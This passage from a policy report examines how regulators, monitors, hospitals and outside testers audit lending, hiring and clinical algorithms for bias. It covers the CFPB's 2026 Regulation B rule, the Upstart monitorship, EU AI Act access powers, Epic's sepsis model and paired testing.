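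They also propose that employers register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. The agency could then see which registered audits were out of date. Registration would not cover employers that think the law doesn't apply to them, unless the city also extended the law to tools that are one factor among several in a hiring decision.

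## Confidential access for regulators and monitors: lending and the EU AI Act

New York City lets each employer decide whether it needs a bias audit and whom to hire for it. Large US lenders, by contrast, must undergo confidential supervisory examinations by their regulators, whether or not anyone has complained.

The regulator picks a lender and asks for its policies, model documentation and loan files. Examiners compare the results for different groups, question the staff and tell the lender what they found. They can direct the lender to correct a weakness, and the agency can start formal enforcement if the lender doesn't. Since 1991 the agencies have also had to refer a lender to the Justice Department if they believe it has a pattern of unlawfully discouraging or refusing applicants.

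A lender has little reason to refuse an examiner on trade-secret grounds, because the examiner must keep what it sees confidential. Privilege is also less of an obstacle, because under federal banking law a lender that gives privileged documents to its regulator can still withhold them from everyone else. A lender can show an examiner the kind of bias tests that Workday withheld from the plaintiffs in Mobley, and not have to show them to a rejected borrower later.

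Examiners can also look for a fairer model, which outsiders can seldom do. Lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke report that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said it would itself search for less discriminatory versions of lenders' models during examinations. In January 2025 the bureau described some examinations of credit-scoring models in its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2025), examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants had worse results than white applicants at credit card lenders that used AI, and suggested that the way the lenders had built or used their models may have contributed. *Supervisory Highlights* does not normally name lenders, so a rejected applicant could not tell whether the finding concerned their application.

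### What lenders test, and why

Because of this secrecy, outsiders knew little about what examinations achieve. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists from dozens of organisations, but nobody from a smaller lender or a state regulator. They had approached more than 100 people, and those who agreed to talk may take fairness more seriously than most.

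Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending. Lenders usually start by ranking their models by risk, and they scrutinize most closely those that approve loans or set prices. Staff then check whether each input is a protected attribute or an obvious proxy for one. A regulator described companies sorting inputs into green, yellow and red lists and banning those on the red list.

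For the riskiest models, lenders calculate impact ratios or similar measures, usually using BISG to estimate race. One lender instead compared the default rates its model predicted for each racial group with the group's past default rates. If the two matched, it considered the model low-risk. This comparison checks whether the model is accurate on average for each group, but not whether an equally accurate model could approve more Black applicants. It also doesn't account for past defaults that worse loan terms may have caused.

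A lender that finds a large gap looks for a less discriminatory model. Most interviewees described removing one input, retraining the model, checking the gap, and repeating this for each input. This method suits a simple model with few inputs, but in a complex model the remaining inputs can often supply much of the information the removed one carried, so the gap barely changes. A few lenders instead trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best.

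Interviewees mostly said that lenders did this work because of examinations rather than lawsuits. One lawyer at a lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and that the motive was mainly to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam". Lenders documented their searches because they expected examiners to ask for them. An interviewee who knew the insurance industry had not seen regular bias testing there and doubted that insurers would do any unless the law required it. These are practitioners' opinions, and they don't measure the effect of starting or stopping examinations. But they come from people on different sides of the process and are consistent with experience in New York, where few employers published an audit while the city barely enforced its law.

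One engineer said that testing mostly covered race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law protects other groups too. Black and colleagues add that lenders rarely ask borrowers for their race, even where the law lets them, because regulators accept BISG instead.

Practice varied widely:

| Choice | Least demanding practice described | More demanding practice described |
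|---|---|---|
| Whether to test | Often no statistical test if the model uses ordinary credit data | Full disparate-impact analysis of every high-risk model |
| How to find a fairer model | Remove one input at a time | Train thousands of candidates |
| Loss of performance the lender accepts | None | 1–2% |
| What the model's developers may learn about bias | Only that they must change the model | Automatic estimates of the gap, a limited number of times |

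The third choice often decides the outcome. Some lenders measure a model by its Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the widest gap between the share of defaulters and the share of good borrowers who score below the same cut-off. If 70% of defaulters and 20% of good borrowers fall below a certain score, and no other cut-off produces a wider gap, the statistic is 0.50. One interviewee said that some developers would reject a fairer model with a statistic of 0.49. In this example, the difference could be that the fairer model catches 69 of every 100 defaulters instead of 70.

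The same interviewee pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or even 5% as conditions change before they retrain it. If a lender tolerates that loss to save itself work, it is hard to see why a smaller loss should rule out a fairer model. The lender could answer that this decline is unavoidable, whereas choosing a weaker model is optional. That would explain why it prefers the stronger model, but not why the difference matters to the business.

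The fair-lending team can only advise. An executive may decide that a fairer model costs too much and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. Several interviewees said their work was then mostly to write a justification that an examiner would accept.

The fourth choice reflects another legal fear, since lenders may not treat applicants differently because of race. Many lenders therefore keep race data from the people who build models, and some also withhold the test results. An engineer said developers were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. One lender gave its developers a tool that estimated bias but limited how often they could use it, because they could infer information about race from enough of its results.

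Regulators had never required a particular method or said how much loss of performance was acceptable. Some interviewees wanted a number they could quote to their colleagues, while others had used the freedom to try better methods. If regulators had required a method, it might well have been removing one input at a time, which several interviewees now consider useless for complex models. A limit on lost performance would have been less likely to become outdated.

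The regime also covers only companies that give credit to consumers, not vendors of credit scores, as Black and colleagues note. Many models originate with these vendors. An examiner can ask a bank how a purchased score affects its Black applicants. The bank can test that on its own loans, but it may not have the vendor's training data or the means to build a fairer score.

### The rule of April 2026

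An examiner enforces the law as the agency currently reads it. The CFPB's final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, removed disparate impact from Regulation B with effect from 21 July. Since 1977 the regulation had said that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit. It now says that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act provides no such test. A lender still breaks the law if it deliberately uses a neutral-looking input as a stand-in for race. But on the bureau's reading, a lender may keep a model that unintentionally rejects Black applicants far more often than white ones, even if an equally accurate model would halve the gap.

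The bureau's argument is mainly about wording. The credit act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, giving great weight to that act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which refers to the result of an action. Employment law has a similar phrase, "otherwise adversely affect", but the credit act has neither. The bureau says that the original regulation relied solely on congressional committee reports, and that these cannot supply what the statute leaves out.

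The National Fair Housing Alliance replies in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" when it described disparate impact in *Griggs*. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act three years after *Griggs*, and a 1976 Senate report named the case as a guide to applying the act. In 1995 and 1997, Congress considered but did not pass bills that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination.

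Their best textual argument concerns another section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. That section has no phrase about results either, yet the Supreme Court read it to include disparate impact. The bureau answers that the section is next to an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and that the credit act contains nothing comparable. That distinction is reasonable, though the Court did not say such an exemption was essential. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the credit act covers disparate impact and two have assumed so without deciding, but none analysed the text closely.

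The bureau also argues that fear of liability may lead lenders to consider race when designing policies, or to avoid new methods that would extend credit to more people. The critics say it offered no example of either from five decades of experience. They also note that a lender can approve one creditworthy applicant without refusing another, so removing a needless barrier harms nobody. Some lenders did not want the change. A trade group whose members include the online lender Upstart told the bureau that disparate-impact liability was a "pro-innovation framework" for preventing discrimination.

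The interviews are relevant to this dispute, although Black and colleagues did not design them for it. Lenders that hide race data from their developers and avoid any technique that uses race in training are not obviously balancing their results by race. But some lenders used estimates of race to choose between finished models, which the bureau might regard as taking race into account. In employment law, the Office of Legal Counsel and its critics disagree over much the same question of whether such a practice is discrimination or a way of preventing it.

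Two lawsuits ask courts to strike down the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington on 27 May. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime and that the schedule for written arguments runs to 12 January 2027. According to the blog's forecast, the case will eventually reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the bureau. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

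### What states and private plaintiffs can still reach

The rule does not abolish disparate impact everywhere. Which claims survive depends on the loan and the state:

| Route | Home loans | Credit cards, car loans and personal loans |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB enforcement of the credit act | Intentional discrimination only | Intentional discrimination only |
| Private suit under the credit act | Disparate impact only if the court rejects the bureau's reading | The same |
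| Private suit under the Fair Housing Act | Disparate impact | Not covered, unless a home secures the loan or the money goes into one |
| State law | Disparate impact in some states | Disparate impact in some states |

The National Consumer Law Center, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs in Massachusetts, sets out these routes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The center considers the laws of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York especially strong. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that practices with a disparate impact may break state law, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. The federal housing department has proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation, but the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on the Fair Housing Act still stands.

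Private suits under the credit act are also harder to win because the act protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A lender might therefore escape liability for what it did while the 2026 rule was in force, whoever wins the present lawsuits.

Lenders that operate nationally still have reasons to test. One commenter told the bureau that banks' fair-lending programmes would hardly change, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue. But BLDS and SolasAI, two of the plaintiffs in Washington, help lenders test their models for bias and say clients have cut back on this work or stopped ordering it. Their account is not neutral, because they must show that the rule harms them in order to sue, but lost contracts are easier to check than most predictions in this dispute. Banking groups also warned that lenders may stop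 correcting disparities for fear that the bureau would treat the correction itself as discrimination.

### When the examiner stops looking

Examinations changed before the rule did. In a 2025 memo, the bureau said it would not carry out bias assessments "based solely on statistical evidence", which Black and colleagues write essentially ended its review of potential disparate impact. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The administration also tried to dismiss nearly two-thirds of the bureau's staff. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court blocked the dismissals in June.

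Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) concludes that lenders will now face claims only where there is evidence of intentional bias, such as emails. Such evidence seldom exists for a model, because its developers may never have discussed race, especially if the lender kept the race data from them.

Outsiders cannot easily take over this work. A private plaintiff starts without the loan files and, except for mortgages, usually without any record of applicants' race. Federal law requires mortgage lenders to publish data on individual applications, including the applicant's race. But the public files leave out credit scores, so they can show a racial gap and not much about its cause.

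State officials have more power than a rejected borrower but, over national banks, less than a federal examiner. In 2005 New York's attorney general asked several national banks for private lending data after public mortgage figures suggested racial disparities. The Supreme Court ruled in Cuomo v. Clearing House Association (2009) that the state could sue such banks to enforce its fair-lending law, but could not use its own subpoenas to inspect them. A state therefore needs enough evidence to sue before it can see the model, whereas a federal examiner could see it on a routine visit.

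Confidentiality makes the loss hard to notice. The public never saw most examination findings for individual lenders, so it has no earlier figures to compare with today's. Outsiders could at least count and criticise New York City's published audits, but they would see no change in what a lender publishes if an examiner stopped asking about disparate impact. Black and colleagues see the secrecy as a trade-off, since it can encourage lenders to be frank with examiners but can also preserve methods that suit the industry and work badly.

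Regular anonymous statistics would reduce this problem with little burden on lenders. Each year, an agency could publish how many models it examined, how many had an impact ratio below 0.80 and how many lenders adopted a fairer alternative. These figures would not reveal trade secrets, and a sudden fall in the number of models examined would show that the agency had reduced its oversight.

### The Upstart monitorship

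A company can also give confidential access to a monitor that it and its critics have agreed on. Upstart's platform uses machine learning to assess people for personal loans, and its model considered applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported on quotes it had requested for made-up borrowers who were similar except for where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid nearly $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University.

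The comparison involved very few quotes and could not show how Upstart treated Black applicants in general. In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organisation, that the law firm Relman Colfax would be an independent monitor. The firm could examine the model and lending data in confidence and would publish its findings. It issued four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

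The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a markedly lower rate than white applicants, but did not find that any input was simply a proxy for race. It then searched for alternative models and concluded that a less discriminatory one might be workable. An outsider requesting quotes could not have done that search. The public learned of the findings because the agreement provided for published reports on a named company, unlike a supervisory examination.

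The monitorship ended without agreement on how much accuracy Upstart should be willing to lose. The monitor favoured accepting an alternative model if its measured performance fell within the statistical uncertainty around the existing model's. Upstart disagreed because a model within that range may still be less accurate and cost lenders money.

If the existing model scores 0.700 on some measure of accuracy, with a margin of error of 0.010, and the alternative scores 0.695, the monitor's approach would count them as equivalent. Upstart has a fair statistical point, because testing both models on the same borrowers can reveal a real difference smaller than either model's margin. But a real difference may be too small to matter. The test in the old Regulation B was whether a less disparate method could "reasonably" meet the lender's business need as well, but the regulation didn't specify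 what loss was reasonable. The people Black and colleagues interviewed were having the same argument inside their companies.

An examiner could have pressed Upstart to resolve the disagreement, but the monitor could only publish it. The arrangement also depended on Upstart's willingness to take part, which a critical report had given it a reason to do. Upstart deserves some credit for agreeing, since few lenders have let a civil-rights law firm search for a fairer version of their model and report on the result. Relman Colfax now represents plaintiffs in the Washington lawsuit against the 2026 rule.

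### The EU's conditional access

The EU's AI Act gives public authorities access to high-risk systems in stages. Each country names market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law. For AI that banks use in lending, this is normally the authority that already supervises the bank. As adopted in 2024, Articles 74 and 77 provide for the following access:

| Authority | What it can obtain | When |
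|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | The vendor's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate | When relevant and necessary for its tasks |
| Market surveillance authority | Source code | On a reasoned request, if it needs the code to assess compliance and checks based on the data and documents have failed or run out |
| Body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body | Documentation that the act requires | When it needs the documents for its work |
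| Body that protects fundamental rights | A technical test of the system, which the market surveillance authority organises | If the documents don't settle whether someone's rights were infringed |

Under the Commission's November 2025 proposal, rights bodies would request documents through the market surveillance authority instead of directly from the company. Vendors would not have to answer several authorities separately, but an equality body would depend on another office that may have different priorities.

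Article 78 requires everyone who obtains information in this way to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, which they must keep secure and delete once they no longer need it. A vendor therefore cannot use secrecy as a general reason to refuse, though it can argue that a particular request goes too far.

Placing source code last makes sense for a fairness audit, because auditors will usually learn more from the training data and from testing the system. A neural network's code may be short and ordinary, while its behaviour depends on millions of parameters. Article 74's rule on source code does not mention parameters, so a vendor might dispute whether an authority can demand them.

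The EU AI Act improves on US lending supervision by applying to vendors directly, so an authority can ask the company that built a credit-scoring system for its training data, even if a bank uses the system. The act also covers hiring software, which no US agency examines routinely. But it allows authorities to inspect without requiring them to do so regularly. The American interviews suggest that lenders prepared because they expected the next examination, so a power that authorities seldom use may not prompt the same preparation.

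Access to a model also does not give regulators the protected attributes. A European authority may find that a bank has never recorded its applicants' ethnicity, because Article 4a does not require it to.

Authorities also cannot do much with these powers yet. The duties for most high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit, were due to apply from August 2026 but now begin in December 2027. Until then, an authority may ask for documentation that a vendor has had no duty to write. The act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Vendors often retrain credit models, so how many of these models stay exempt will depend largely on whether authorities treat retraining as a significant change.

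The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, such as the large language models on which other companies build hiring tools. An implementing act of August 2026 covers its access to these models and the independent experts it may appoint to evaluate them. The experts could examine a language model in more depth than an employer can. But they check whether the developer meets its own duties and whether the model poses large-scale risks, so an evaluation would not normally establish whether one employer's screening tool advances women less often than men.

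## Hospitals as auditors of the software they buy

A US hospital that buys a predictive model usually has most of the data it needs for a fairness audit. Its records contain the model's scores, each patient's age and sex, and usually their race. Unlike an employer's records, they also show what later happened to the people the model ranked low. A European hospital may hold the same data, but it would need an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR to use them for an audit.

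Medical records can still mislead an auditor. If a warning prompts doctors to treat a patient early enough to prevent an illness, the warning looks like a false alarm. People who see doctors less often also have fewer recorded diagnoses, so they can look healthier than they are.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known audit of this kind. Many US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose which patients with complex needs would get extra help, such as more attention from nurses. At the academic hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of about 43,500 white and 6,100 Black patients. They also knew what the vendor had trained the algorithm to predict,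 and they did not need its code.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed more uncontrolled illness among Black patients, so the finding did not depend on diagnoses alone.

The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and health systems treated that as a measure of how much care the patient needed. The algorithm did not use race, but Black patients had less access to care, and their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An algorithm that predicted cost correctly therefore scored them lower than equally sick white patients.

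Other common tests would have missed this. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same healthcare costs, so the algorithm would have passed a check that compares predictions with results for each group, like the one a lender described to Black and colleagues. An impact ratio would have wrongly shown white patients as the disfavoured group, with a ratio of about 0.65, because Black patients were 12% of the people in the study but 17.7% of those above the cut-off. Only someone who could compare the scores with patients' health could see the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting it would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

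The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they built a version that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure. Publicly, the manufacturer, Optum, said that the algorithm predicted cost accurately, as intended, and that health systems should combine its scores with other information. That was accurate, but health systems were using the score to decide who got help and had little reason to suspect that it understated some patients' needs.

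*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so its findings may not apply elsewhere. The manufacturer's national check largely resolves that concern for this algorithm, but not for other vendors' products.

### Outside tests of Epic's sepsis model

Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, supplies hospitals with a model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on patients at the university's hospital. They measured an AUC of 0.63. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.50. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* says Epic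 had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases in the Michigan test, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it, and that customers could already see its formula. Tuning the alert threshold could have changed the 33% and the 12%, but not the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

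Later tests mostly supported the Michigan researchers. The meta-analysis combined three studies covering 922,754 patients or hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.65. Outside tests came closer to Epic's figures for another model, which predicts unplanned returns to hospital. They averaged 0.70, and Epic had reported 0.73.

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in November 2022. It learns from each hospital's data, whereas the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. That is a large improvement, but most alerts were still false alarms and results varied a good deal between institutions.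 The study advises hospitals to test the model on their own patients.

All these figures describe accuracy for patients as a whole. A fairness audit would calculate the share of sepsis cases the model caught in separate groups, such as Black patients and white patients. A hospital that has done the overall test can usually do this by splitting the same records by race.

### How many hospitals test for bias

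In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, about 65% of US hospitals said they used AI or other predictive models, mostly from the vendor of their health records software. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias, according to a January 2025 analysis in *Health Affairs*. A federal analysis of the 2024 survey found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI and that about three-quarters of those had evaluated it for bias.

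The increase in bias testing may be smaller than it looks. The survey asks hospitals how many of their models they have evaluated, so the result depends on whether analysts count hospitals that tested only some. The answers are also self-reported, and a hospital could count a model as tested after one comparison of men and women.

Hospitals that want to do more have no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use produce biased results, according to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*. In June 2026, officials at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said the sector had asked the department for help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

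### The duty under Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health-insurance law of 2010, forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Nearly every hospital receives such money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers AI, other predictive models and clinical algorithms, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*.

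Since May 2025 the rule has also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or another protected attribute as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Whether an effort is reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and resources and on what the vendor has told it. The rule does not prescribe a statistical test or require hospitals to publish anything.

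The cost algorithm shows the weakness of selecting tools by their inputs. It used age and sex, which are listed attributes, so a hospital would have had to consider it, but the input that caused the racial bias was not on the list. If a similar tool used none of the listed attributes, a hospital would have no duty to look for risks in it, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

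These provisions are still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. In a June 2026 notice, HHS listed the affected provisions, which do not include the provision on decision tools, and confirmed that the rest of the rule still applies.

Enforcement is less certain. The presidential order of April 2025 directs all federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which cover unintended harm, the kind a model like the cost algorithm typically causes. HHS may therefore put little pressure on a hospital that ignores its duty.

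### Model cards and their removal

Another federal rule made vendors give hospitals information about their predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies electronic health-record software, issued the rule in January 2024. It set new requirements for "decision support interventions", including predictive tools (ONC, 2024). Since January 2025, vendors of certified software have had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). These include the tool's developer, funding, intended patients, training data, validation and known risks. People often call this disclosure a model card.

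Vendors could meet this requirement without revealing their most valuable secrets, because the attributes are descriptions and test results, not code, parameters or patient records. Healthcare Dive reported that vendors had to show the information only to a limited set of identified users, so competitors had no general right to see it.

On 26 October 2026 ONC issued a final rule, HTI-5, that abolishes the model-card requirement and ends vendors' duty to apply risk management to these tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), so model cards are still required until then. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still drops model cards completely,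 as ONC had proposed.

According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, equivalent to about $108 million a year indefinitely (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

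A large majority of public comments on model cards opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, rather than bedside clinicians. This answers ONC's first reason well, because a buyer needs to read a card only before a purchase and after an update.

ONC's argument that other rules will protect patients is also weak. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule. That rule binds hospitals, whose ability to comply depends partly on what their vendors disclose. Removing the cards therefore makes it harder for hospitals to comply.

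The EHR Association (2026), the vendors' trade body, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but its short statement did not mention model cards. Vendors may keep supplying model cards voluntarily. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the same 31 items in their purchase contracts and after every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small hospital has less bargaining power.

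### What a hospital may share with an auditor

The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), lets a hospital use patient records without consent for "health care operations", which include assessing quality and auditing. A hospital can therefore compare a model's errors by race with its own staff. It can also involve outsiders in several ways:

| Arrangement | What the auditor can see | Main condition |
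|---|---|---|
| Auditor works for the hospital as a "business associate" | Identifiable records, limited to what the audit needs | A contract that restricts use of the data and requires security |
| Limited data set | Race, dates and ZIP codes, but no names or street addresses | An agreement not to identify or contact patients |
| De-identified data | Race and sex, but usually only years and broad areas | Removal of 18 kinds of identifier, or an expert's finding that the risk of identification is very small |
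| Research with identifiable records | What the study needs | Patients' permission, or a waiver from a review board |

An audit counts as research if its main purpose is to produce generalizable knowledge, so an audit designed for publication in a medical journal usually has to go to a review board. State laws can be stricter, and federal rules give extra protection to records of addiction treatment.

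HIPAA also allows an auditor hired by each of several hospitals to combine their records, if the contracts permit this and the analysis serves the hospitals' own operations. Workday's contracts prohibit combining applicant data in this way, and Article 4a may prohibit it for sensitive data in the EU.

HIPAA protects patients' data but not the vendor's model. An auditor who only compares the model's scores with patients' later illnesses needs no other data, and the hospital can usually provide both without the vendor's help. If the audit requires the model's formula or training data, the vendor's contract and trade-secret law may still block access.

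### Where the customer falls short as auditor

Many hospitals lack people who can do this work. A small hospital may employ nobody who can extract the scores, define the illness correctly and account for missing data. The *Health Affairs* analysis found that hospitals with higher profit margins, and those in a larger health system, were more likely to test models on their own patients.

Small hospitals also have too few cases. Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, 7% of them develop sepsis, and 10% of those with sepsis are Black. It then has 630 cases among other patients and 70 among Black patients. If the model catches about a third of cases in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

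1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 / 70 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 630) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percentage points. The hospital could detect only a very large gap. One with 1,000 admissions would have about seven Black patients with sepsis, too few for a useful comparison in a single year.

Ten small hospitals could pool their records through a shared auditor, which works well if they all use the same model. When a model learns from each hospital's own data, as Epic's second sepsis model does, the pooled figure averages ten different models and could hide a serious gap at one hospital.

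For the same reason, a hospital cannot safely rely on another hospital's results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of Epic's first model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. This variation supports Epic's point that local conditions matter, but it also means that a vendor's good results from a few sites are weak evidence of how the model will perform at the next hospital. Vendors could help by testing their models at many more hospitals and publishing the results for each group of patients.

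A hospital may also have reasons not to audit its software thoroughly. The patients in the 2019 study were covered by contracts under which the hospital shared the financial risk of their care. Such a hospital benefits from identifying patients whose care will be expensive, so a cost-based score may help it financially even if the score overlooks sick people whose care costs less. An audit that finds discrimination also creates evidence against the hospital, because Section 1557 applies to the hospital that uses the tool.

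Customers that find problems do not always tell the public. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the pilot's first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors without announcing it. The records came out through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the approval rate to 84%. These figures show what a customer can learn by recording when people overrule a model, although they do not compare groups of patients.

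Contracts can stop a hospital that does want to publish. Some health-record vendors used to forbid customers to discuss faults in their software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 bars vendors of certified software from restricting communication about matters such as usability, security and users' experience. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) does not list that condition among those HTI-5 changes. Vendors may still protect their intellectual property and restrict discussion of parts of the software that users do not see. A hospital could argue that a high rate of missed sepsis cases is part of its users' experience, while a vendor might say that the analysis exposes how its model works. The rule does not cover companies whose products are outside the certification programme, as many separate AI tools are, so a hospital that wants to publish its tests of such a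 tool has to negotiate that right before it signs the contract.

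## Researchers and testers who audit without the company's consent

Journalists, campaigners and university researchers usually have no contract with a vendor and no legal power to inspect its model. If they test it without asking permission, they are carrying out an adversarial audit. They may submit matched applications, collect what a website shows its users, or ask people to share the decisions they received. Hartmann and colleagues use "third-party audit" for any audit by an organisation that has no contract with the company. This includes audits by regulators, but regulators can demand access.

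Such audits can get quick results. Katyal describes a 2016 report by the news organisation ProPublica, which revealed that Facebook sorted users by "ethnic affinity" and let advertisers exclude some of these groups. Facebook at first defended the categories, but three months later removed them for housing, credit and employment advertisements.

Outsiders can use donated data to study systems they cannot query. In 2018 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany asked people to donate the credit reports they had received from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. Donors are not a random sample, because someone with a puzzling score has more reason to take part than someone with a good one. The donations can therefore expose odd scores but are weak evidence of the gap between groups.

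### Testing in pairs

Government economists developed the original audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing, as Hartmann and colleagues note. Two testers, one Black and one white, give the same landlord similar accounts of their income and family and ask about the same flat. Neither could detect discrimination alone, because each sees only how the landlord treats them. Job applicants screened by a model likewise see only how it treats them, so they can't detect discrimination alone either.

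US law accepts that testers deceive the companies they audit. In Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982), the Supreme Court held that a Black tester could sue under the Fair Housing Act if a landlord had falsely told her that nothing was available, even if she never meant to rent. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) later used the method on paper, sending nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names received about 50% more replies than those with typically Black names.

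Suppose an auditor sends a hiring model 500 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. The model treats both applications alike in 440 pairs, advances only the man in 40 and advances only the woman in 20. Men therefore advance 4 percentage points more often (20/500). If the model favored neither sex, the 60 pairs with different results should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur by chance a little over 1% of the time. This is good evidence that the model reacts to sex or to whatever signals it, such as a first name.

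An auditor can estimate disparate impact, which pairs alone do not show, by varying one neutral feature at a time and checking how common that feature is in each group. In the earlier example, a career break cut an applicant's chance of advancing from 30% to 7.5%, a drop of 22.5 percentage points. If a labour survey found that 40% of women in the occupation and no men had taken a break, the auditor could estimate a gap of 0.40 × 22.5 = 9 percentage points between women and men. The estimate may be wrong if the survey is inaccurate or if the employer's applicants differ from the people surveyed.

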